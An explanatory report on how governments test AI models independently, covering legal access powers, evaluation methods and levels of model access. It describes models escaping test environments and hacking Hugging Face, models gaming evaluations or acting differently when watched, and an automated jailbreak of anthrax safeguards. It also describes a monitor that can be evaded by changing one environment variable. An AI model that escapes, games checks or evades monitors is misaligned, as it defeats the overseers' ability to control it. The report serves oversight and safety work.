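# How much independent model-testing capacity AI regulators need, and how it is measured

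## What independent model testing is and who does it for governments

Independent model testing is the examination of an AI model by people who do not answer to the company that built it. Several governments have set up their own testing bodies since 2023. Without one, officials who want to know whether a chatbot could help somebody make a bioweapon depend largely on what the developer, which has a product to sell, chooses to tell them. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British testing body as prime minister, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that it was needed because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

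The practical question for any such body is whether the state can still find out what a model does when the developer refuses access. Officials in London and Brussels faced this question in 2026. In September the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), recounting the episode from press reports in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access was restored after 17 days and that the institute had no legal power to insist on it.

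EU institutions took longer to get access. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not release it to the public. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that EU institutions had not received it. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company would give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By September ENISA was testing a version called Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Commission had pressed for access, but Anthropic decided who received it and when.

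A state still has options if a developer refuses to let it test a model. If it has compelled access, which a developer must give by law or face a penalty, it can issue an order. If it has only voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and can withdraw, it can wait for the public release and test the product as any customer might, but by then the public is using it too. Open-weight models are easier to test because anyone with enough computing power can download their trained parameters and run them. In 2026, the American testing centre assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mythos was not open-weight, and neither are many frontier models, the ones at or near the highest level of general capability when released.

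### The four parts of testing capacity

Independent testing capacity is a public body's ability to choose a model, test it, reach its own conclusion and report it without needing the developer's consent. This requires a legal right to test, staff who know how to do it, money for salaries and computing, and the power to publish the results. Having more of one does little to make up for lacking another, as four hypothetical cases illustrate.

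A science ministry can have excellent engineers and computers ready and still be unable to test a model before launch, because it has no right to. For example, if a company plans to launch a model in three weeks and the ministry asks to examine it first, the company's lawyers can reply that the schedule leaves no time. The engineers would then learn about the model on launch day, from the company's own safety report.

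In the country next door, the law gives the regulator a right of access to models. The regulator orders the developer to open its model, and the developer complies within the week. But the regulator's staff are lawyers and policy officials who have never built a test of biological knowledge, so they ask the developer which tests to run. The developer recommends its own, and the results match those it has already published.

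A shortage of money can be harder to see from outside. Suppose an agency has both the order and the people, and tests whether a model can break into a simulated company network. Outcomes vary from run to run, so the team wants 200 attempts, but the computing budget covers only five. The model succeeds once. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 72%, so the agency can tell the minister almost nothing even though it ran a real test. The same share of successes in 200 attempts would have narrowed the range to roughly 15% to 26%.

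A testing body discovers that a simple trick defeats a chatbot's filters, but its access agreement requires the developer's approval before it can publish anything. The developer fixes part of the problem, disputes the rest and withholds approval, so a hospital about to buy the chatbot never learns of the finding.

The words "without the developer's consent" set a high bar. Testers usually learn more when they can talk to the developer's engineers, but the definition concerns what a public body can still do once that cooperation stops.

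### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. It begins with the choice of a risk, which matters because testers won't find dangers they don't look for. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed a chemistry test called DualChem with the American government's testing centre. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

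"Chemistry" is too broad to test, so evaluators next turn the risk into a specific question they can answer. DualChem examines how much a novice could gain from a language model when trying to produce something potentially helpful, and how models handle requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Evaluators call this gain "uplift", meaning the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows.

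Then someone has to build the test suite, a reusable set of tasks, scoring rules and software for one area of risk. For DualChem, experts curated 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The team kept the questions out of circulation. Models learn from widely distributed tests, and a model trained on the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This is one argument for governments owning their own tests.

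Some suites use tasks instead of questions. To test hacking skill, AISI has used a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled person 20 hours, a figure that indicates how hard the task is. The same software can run many suites and record what the model does. AISI publishes its own, called Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it.

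To run the suite, testers choose which version of the model to test, whether its filters are on, which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets. They then score the output. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem and checked whether the answers were correct, whether the model treated a question as risky, whether it answered anyway, and how its assessment of the risk compared with the experts'.

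Testers still have to interpret a model's score. If a novice with a chatbot completes a dangerous procedure, they must know how far the same novice would have got with a search engine. They should also check that the model solved the task and did not find a way round it; the American centre has published a research post on models that cheat on evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency to which the centre belongs, argues in its guidance on statistics that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model when they analyse results. The methods are still unsettled, even for central quantities such as uplift. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft about how to measure it.

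The last step is the report, which should record the model version, the test conditions, the result and how sure the testers are of it. It may go to the developer, other agencies, the public or all of them. When AISI finds a weakness, it shares the result with the developer, whose engineers try to fix it and report back.

### Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards

A model's capability, behaviour and safeguards need separate tests, though headlines about a "dangerous" model tend to conflate them. The AI Security Institute's research questions treat them separately. They include how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks (capability), how reliably the systems behave as intended (behaviour), and how effective current safety features are at preventing misuse (safeguards).

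Testers set up capability tests and safeguard tests differently. In a capability test they try to prevent refusals, because a model that declines to answer scores low whatever it knows. In a safeguard test they leave the refusals in place and test the product as the public will get it. In one safeguard test in spring 2026, which The New York Times watched, four AISI experts asked a chatbot in various ways for the ingredients of anthrax, and it declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The useful finding in a test like this is how much effort and skill the attack took, since an outside attacker would need the same.

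Behaviour is probably the hardest to test. Testers want to know what a model does when nobody is trying to trick it, for instance whether it stays within its instructions while working alone on a long task. A model that recognises a test may act differently than it would in ordinary use, and AISI studies whether models do this. A behaviour test that finds no problems therefore deserves more caution than a safeguard test that finds none, because in a safeguard test the testers have at least tried as hard as they could to get past the safeguards.

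### Regulators, testing bodies and paid contractors

A testing body is any public organisation that tests AI models. A regulator is a public body that can order a developer to do something and penalise refusal. One organisation can be both, but AISI is only a testing body. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, described AISI's role as building an evidence base on risks to inform government decisions. If AISI thinks a model is unsafe and the developer disagrees, AISI can only advise.

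Members of the House of Commons have come to see reliance on voluntary cooperation as a weakness. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that it does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ. Computer Weekly wrote before the 2024 general election that another Commons committee had raised reports that the institute could not get some of the models developers had agreed to share. Ministers have since moved towards legal powers. Smith's critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), describes a clause tabled in October that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

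The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. This seems right, since engineers may speak more freely to a scientist than to an inspector who can fine them. But the argument is only a reason to give regulatory powers to a different office. A separate regulator could order access and pass the model to the testers. A trusted technical body with no such regulator behind it still went 17 days without new models in 2026.

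Private firms also test models, and it matters who hired them. A contractor paid by a developer may do honest and skilful work, but the developer still picks the firm, agrees the questions with it and supplies the version to test, and the contract determines who reads the result. A government that receives such a report learns something from it, but it has not chosen the model or the questions, and it cannot order a second test if the first looks odd.

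DualChem is an intermediate case. Scale is a private company, but it worked under a joint research agreement with the government, which chose the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of government relations, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the exercise in any field and so give officials "a true governmentwide testing capacity". That overstates what a contractor can supply, because the public body still needs people who can run the finished tests, spot their flaws and draw their own conclusions. Fenkell accepts part of this, leaving the analysis and policy decisions to the government. Scale also builds testing systems for private clients, so officials have reason to ask whether any of the models it scores belong to those clients.

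### The British, American and European bodies

**The UK AI Security Institute** began as the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It took its present name in 2025. It tests models before and after release, by agreement with the developers. It belonged to the science department until a reorganisation in July 2026, when *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced that responsibility for it would move to the Cabinet Office.

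**The American centre** has had three names. It started under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations". In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on another agency. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, says the centre's task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations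 of national security risks.

**The European AI Office** is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It is the only regulator of the three, and the European Commission's *European AI Office* lists its powers to evaluate models, demand information and apply sanctions. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that, during the dispute over Mythos, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access "if needed" once the office's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

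## Checking whether the regulator has a legal right to test

A legal right to test has to come from a statute. Ministers can announce a testing programme without one, so the check starts with the wording of the law or bill. These are the questions to put to it:

1. Who can give the order? If the testers have to persuade another office to act, that office holds the power and the testers advise it.
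2. What has to happen first? A law may allow a test at any time, or only after an accident, a warning or a failed request for documents.
3. Which models does the order reach, and at what stage? A power over products on sale may miss a model that only the company's own staff use.
4. What access can the order demand? Typing questions into a chatbot reveals much less than running the model with its filters off.
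5. How soon must the developer comply? An order that takes a month to bite is no use for a launch next week.
6. What does refusal cost, and can anyone hold the model back while the dispute runs?

Of the British, American and European bodies, only the European AI Office has a statute that covers all of these questions, though some of its provisions are weaker than they look.

### How the EU orders a test

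The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents, Article 92 lets it test a model, and Article 93 lets it require changes, up to taking the model off the market. Article 101 lets it fine providers that fail to comply with any of the three.

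Under Article 91 the Commission can ask for technical documentation, summaries of training data and reports on the model. Requesting these is often the easiest way to learn about a model, but it doesn't test the model. If the developer never checked whether its model helps people make nerve agents, there will be no results to request.

The official text of the European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office the right to evaluate a model on either of two grounds. It may check that the developer is meeting its duties, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole, but only in general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

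Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives a novice little help in growing a pathogen, but leaves out how many people took part in the trial. The Commission asks for the missing details and gets two vague paragraphs. It can then order its own test, because the documents don't show whether the developer did what the Act requires. Or suppose outside researchers show that the model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. The Commission can then order a test on the systemic-risk ground without requesting documents first.

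Article 92 lets the office investigate systemic risk "in particular following" a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Commission. That wording also allows the office to act without an alert, although Christoph presents the alert as the trigger. The office could probably justify testing every systemic-risk model this way if it wanted to, but it would have to make the case for each model separately, because every request for access must state its purpose and reasons. Article 92 does not require developers to wait for a test before launching a model.

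The office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, before it evaluates a model, but the Board has no veto. The office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access, but the developer has no right to demand one.

If the Commission then decides to demand access, it follows the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026). Its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The Commission can ask for anything from a programming interface to the model's weights and the same access as the developer's own employees. The developer must not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation.

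The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the test. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, draw on a standing list after an open call, or buy the work through the EU's procurement rules. In judging whether an expert is independent, it must consider shared owners, managers or staff, and any contract with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission can still consider the firms with the most practice in testing frontier models, which probably gained that experience by working for developers. The developer under test can object to an expert, giving reasons, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

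### How long a refusal can last and what it costs

The Commission sets the deadline for giving access, as neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation specifies a number of days. The developer must comply "without undue delay", and the Commission may extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons. The law therefore allows a very short deadline, but it is harder to say what happens if the developer misses it.

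If a developer has a 14-day deadline and refuses on the last day, the Commission could send its preliminary findings, which set out its case for a fine, on day 15. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages, so the Commission couldn't impose a fine before about day 36. A real case would take much longer, since officials need time to write the findings and the developer can ask to see the file. By comparison, the British institute's loss of access in September lasted 17 days. A developer willing to pay a fine can therefore deny the Commission access for the weeks around a launch, when testing is most useful.

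Under Article 101(1), as adopted in 2024, a developer that fails to give access for an Article 92 evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to every other breach the article lists, including ignoring a request for information, defying a measure under Article 93 and breaking the Act's other relevant rules. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently before it can fine the developer.

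Christoph gives a lower cap for refused access and unanswered information requests, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Those figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies, so Christoph seems to have mixed up the provisions. Christoph puts 3% of turnover for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion, and 1% would be a third of that. The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% is more.

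These are maximum fines, and the Commission has to set each one in proportion to the gravity and length of the breach. It may also be slow to impose fines. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. A company deciding whether to open its model to testing may not worry much about a fine that could be two years away.

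A penalty that grew every day would give a provider more reason to comply quickly. Article 101 of the EU AI Act and the Implementing Regulation both mention such penalties, calling them "periodic penalty payments", but Article 101(1) grants only the power to fine. A similar law should include the daily penalty in the clause that grants that power.

The developer can't simply wait until it can no longer be fined. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each request for documents or access restarts the five years, up to a total of normally ten years. Time spent in the EU's Court of Justice doesn't count.

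The faster tool is an interim measure, which lets the Commission order emergency steps against a developer, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens any proceedings. The Commission must find that the developer appears, on first examination, to have broken the Act (a prima facie finding), and that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. Refusing access might itself count as the breach. Urgency is harder to show, because the Commission would have to show a risk of serious damage from a model that it hasn't been allowed to examine. Evidence from another country's testers or from the developer's own safety report might be enough.

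A developer could also challenge such an order in court. The Commission created the interim power in procedural rules based on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act. Those articles cover the arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and the developer might well argue that they do not allow the Commission to ban a product.

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about it. A developer that blocks the evaluation therefore delays that order too. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In talks beforehand, the developer may offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

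### Models that have not reached the market

A right to test that begins at launch does not cover models while they are only inside the company. Some of the most capable models are never sold, or stay inside the company for months first. Staff may use them to write code and run experiments, and a model that breaks out of its test environment can do damage even if it has no customers.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act lets the Commission test a model that does AI research for its own developer. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, that puts such a model outside the Commission's reach. But recital 97 of the Act describes models with systemic risk as always subject to the relevant obligations.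 The definition is the stronger text because the recital is explanatory and not binding.

"The market" also means the EU market. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models were not yet in force when Anthropic withheld Mythos from EU institutions in the spring. If they had been, the Commission's lawyers would probably have had to show first that a model kept from the general public was on the EU market at all, which alone could have taken weeks.

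The definition also leaves out narrow models, because it covers only those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A system trained only to design proteins might be more useful to a bioweapons programme than any chatbot and still fall outside Article 92.

The emergency power in the Implementing Regulation applies before launch, since it allows the Commission to keep a model from entering the market. In practice, this helps most when the developer has already announced the model's release. The Commission may be unable to issue an order if the developer does not intend to release the model.

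### Britain's argument over mandatory testing

The British institute has none of these powers. The government relies on the companies for access to their models, although Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in October that it "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants that to change. Its November report lists ten gaps in the British framework, including no statutory right of access to models, weak controls on models used inside companies before release, and no power to restrict or halt deployment. These gaps depend on one another. If testers had a right of access but no one could stop a release, a model they had reported as dangerous could still go on sale.

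On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that a British law would do little to constrain frontier development, which is concentrated in the United States and China. He also argued that if Britain legislated alone, it could lose access to foreign models, including those it needs to defend itself against risks from other advanced models. The government would rather seek common international safeguards during its presidency of the G20 in 2027, including a proposed Manchester Compact on AI safety. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has said he wants to keep the option of acting before those talks finish.

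The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, argued the opposite at the Doha Forum. She said developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is in aviation and drug development.

Reynolds has a point about jurisdiction, which the committee partly concedes. Its report notes that firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. A British order would have force mainly because the company wants to sell in Britain, and a company that found the order too burdensome could decide not to launch there. Britain could also lose some of its contact with the two countries. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the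 institute with maintaining that contact as they develop more powerful systems, but describes its path as delicate at a time of growing calls for regulation.

The events of 2026 give his argument only limited support. Britain, which had no testing law, got access to Mythos well before the EU did, as he would expect. But the EU couldn't yet order access, so this shows little about what happens when a regulator can. Britain also lost access in September, despite having no testing law.

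He was also answering a broader proposal than a right to order tests, the power that matters most for testing capacity. A rule that every advanced model must pass an independent test before sale would delay launches, and a company might well skip a mid-sized market to avoid it. A right to order a test when officials see a reason, as in Article 92, delays no launches by default, so a developer would have much less cause to leave Britain over it. Ministers seem to see the difference, judging by the inspection clause that Smith described. If it passes, Britain could have a power to test while its business secretary still opposes mandatory testing, without contradiction.

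### What three bills in Congress would add

The American centre also tests by agreement, though developers may feel some pressure to agree. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors would still be the developers' contractors, and a practice that depends on White House pressure can end when the president loses interest in it.

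In September a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent. Their letter, on the website of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." Members of Congress have since put forward three detailed proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December.

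| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The developer, unless the government blocks a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model first |
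| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the commerce secretary does not block it |

FRONTIER would require the least of developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original bill in July with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes audits, incident reports and duties that vary with the size of the developer, under uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revision would keep stronger state laws in place and set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision.

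MONITOR would shift the burden of delay onto developers. Under the EU's rules, a developer that stalls can keep selling its model while the Commission builds a case. If the developer needs approval before it can sell, each week without a completed test costs it revenue, so it has a strong reason to give testers access quickly. But a regulator with too few testers will face pressure from companies and their investors over delayed products, and it may start approving models it has barely examined.

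Both bills leave the testing to outside organisations. The tests could be good, but the state would hold the power to decide and might not gain the ability to test models itself. Much would depend on who picks the verifier, who pays it and whether the regulator can order a second test.

SAFE AI is the only one of the three that would have the government do the testing itself. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release, which would close the gap left by the EU's definition. Hashim and colleagues add that SAFE AI would let the federal testing centre, which they call by its earlier name, CAISI, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. These powers would make the centre a regulator as well as a testing body. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*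 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties for violations and an emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, government evaluators might not have a right to enter a company until September 2028. Even March looks optimistic, because Beyer was still inviting comments on the text in November and Maloy is the only Republican sponsor. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

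### New York's testing centre

Without waiting for Congress, New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a state centre on 10 November that will check AI companies' work instead of taking their word for it, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026). The centre plans to test frontier systems independently, conduct scientific research and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). Researchers will examine whether systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they compromise privacy (CBS News, 2026, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). The centre will be based at Binghamton University and use computing power from Empire AI, a state initiative (News 12, 2026, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful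 systems*).

That gives the state people and computers, but its legal authority over developers comes from the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, the act imposes transparency, compliance, safety and reporting duties on large developers and gives the state's Department of Financial Services wider authority. The state's new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

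A law that requires developers to report to the state does not by itself require them to give the state's scientists access to a model. The centre can test open-weight models and released chatbots without such a requirement. To test a closed model a month before its release, the centre will need either the developer's agreement or a law that lets it, or the oversight office acting for it, demand access.

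## Getting the access that a test needs

Testing bodies can get access to a model in four ways: through open weights, a customer account, an agreement with the developer or a legal order. How much the developer can interfere with the test depends mostly on the type of access.

### Four routes to a model

Downloading the weights leaves the developer with the least control. Once the model is on the testing body's own computers, the developer can't see the questions, slow the answers or withdraw the model. Testers can retrain it, remove its refusals and repeat the test a year later. But the developer decides when to publish the weights, and testing can't start until then. The developer can also attach a licence that restricts use, or keep its next model closed. The downloaded copy also lacks the filters the company runs around its own chatbot, so testers learn little about how that chatbot handles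 a dangerous request.

A customer account is cheap and quick to open, but the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can record every prompt and limit the number of requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that these rate limits may prevent statistically significant results, and that a product's guardrails can hide what the model can do. The developer may also replace the model behind a product name during a test, so testers should fix the exact version where the interface lets them.

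Terms of service also commonly forbid attempts to get round a product's safeguards, which a safeguard test has to make, and let the company suspend or close the account. A company that notices thousands of prompts about anthrax may close the account without knowing that a government sent them. Written permission would protect the account but would also tell the developer whose prompts to watch, so a testing body has to choose between protection from closure and going unnoticed.

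For some tests, a customer account is still the right choice. Singapore's AI safety institute advises evaluators testing a whole system to access it the way its users do.

Voluntary agreements can give testers access that customers cannot buy. In May 2026 the American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), the agreements cover tests before and after release, some in classified settings, and developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. These give testers more time, but the finished model may behave differently.

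The developer decides which version to share, how early and for how long. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside evaluators may get anything from no time before release to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Terms can also change with politics. UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026) reports that the American centre's 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic have since been renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's directives. An outside party can even cause an agreement to fail, as happened to AISI in September when the White House intervened.

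Even when a regulator can compel access, the developer can dispute the scope of an order. The EU's rules require access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. If the Commission says it is checking whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, the developer's lawyers will ask why the Commission needs the weights. A developer can also comply unhelpfully by giving testers access to an undocumented system and leaving them to work out how to run it.

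### What each level of access can show

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide model access into three types. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access adds the rest, including the ability to retrain the model. Black-box access covers both a public chatbot and a special version without safeguards, although the two are very different for someone planning a test.

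Suppose a testing body wants to know whether a new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. It can use the ordinary interface to test what a member of the public could get from the product today.

Evaluators can use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has the safeguards removed, to test how much the model would help someone do harm if its safeguards failed. The testing body wants to know this before release because people do find ways past safeguards afterward.

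If the helpful-only version gives a protocol with a step missing, testers need to find out whether the model was unable to supply the step or withheld it. They can look in the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards its reply. Companies often show customers only a summary of this text, so testers have to ask for the raw version. A model may not write down everything that affects its answer, but testers can still use the chain of thought to tell a real limit from a disguised refusal.

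Grey-box access helps testers measure rare answers. If a model gives a harmful one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, testers who can only send prompts need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they could see the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, they could read the risk directly.

Testers with access to the weights can check whether someone else could bring out an ability that the developer trained the model to suppress. For example, they can retrain the model on a small set of virology texts and repeat the test. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognised the test. A developer can offer retraining on its own machines, so this level of access doesn't always require handing over a copy of the weights.

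To learn whether the company would notice if its own AI agents misbehaved, testers need access to internal systems and staff, which none of these levels provides. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that software reads from its surroundings, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. Nobody could have found this flaw by questioning the model, and METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

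A higher level of access doesn't always include everything in the levels below it. A tester with downloaded weights can remove the safeguards and read the reasoning but may never speak to the developer's engineers, while a tester inside the company may interview engineers for months without having access to the weights. An access request should therefore list the items the test needs instead of naming a level.

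Developers have some good reasons to hesitate before giving outsiders access. Outsiders can use a model's output probabilities to work out its size and design, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyber attack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as personnel screening, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. Developers have one less reason to delay access if a testing body already has such arrangements.

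### Article 2 as a specification

Article 2 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lists what a tester may need to demand. Anyone drafting an access order or negotiating a voluntary agreement could start from this list, including testing bodies outside the EU.

It includes access to the weights, which testers need to retrain the model and study its internal activity, but not necessarily a copy of them. If the weights stay on the developer's machines, the developer can cut the connection during a dispute. If the testing body takes a copy, it must protect one of the most valuable files in the industry from theft. Article 2 doesn't specify where the weights will be kept or how long access will last, so the order should settle both.

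The list also covers the infrastructure that hosts the model. A commercial model sits behind other software, such as hidden instructions and filters. Testers who can examine that software can tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, and whether they are testing the same version the public uses.

The Commission may also ask to inspect and modify the state of the system while it is running. For example, testers could pause an agent halfway through a task, delete any clues that it is being tested, and see whether it then behaves worse. That would be one way to deal with models that act differently when tested.

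Outsiders can't ask by name for an internal tool they don't know exists, but with employee-level access they can ask for whatever the staff have. The term "employee" is too broad, though, because someone in marketing may see little more than a customer does. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose parity with employees who do similar risk assessments or with senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended. An order could adopt that wording. Article 2 doesn't mention interviews, however, so a tester might have an engineer's permissions but no right to interview the engineer.

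The Commission can specify minimum performance, including latency (the wait for each reply) and throughput (the total volume the system handles in a given time). Low throughput can delay a test by weeks. If an agency wants to make 200 attempts at breaking into a simulated network, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the test needs 400 million tokens. That takes just under three days at 100,000 tokens a minute, but four weeks at 10,000, by which time the model may be on sale. Latency matters most for agents, which work one step at a time. An agent that takes 1,000 steps finishes in 50 minutes if each reply takes three seconds, and in more than eight hours if each takes 30.

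The Commission may also require the developer to disable logging of its access, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that can read the test questions could train the model on them, or fix only those answers and not the wider weakness. Some questions are also dangerous or secret. Voluntary arrangements tend to favour logging. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that developers log what evaluators do and be ready to revoke access quickly, to protect trade secrets. With logging off, the developer can't spot an intruder using a tester's stolen account, so the testing body should keep its own logs.

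### Evaluators inside the company

In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the European Commission's AI Office defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. Interest in the idea grew after July, when OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the incident.

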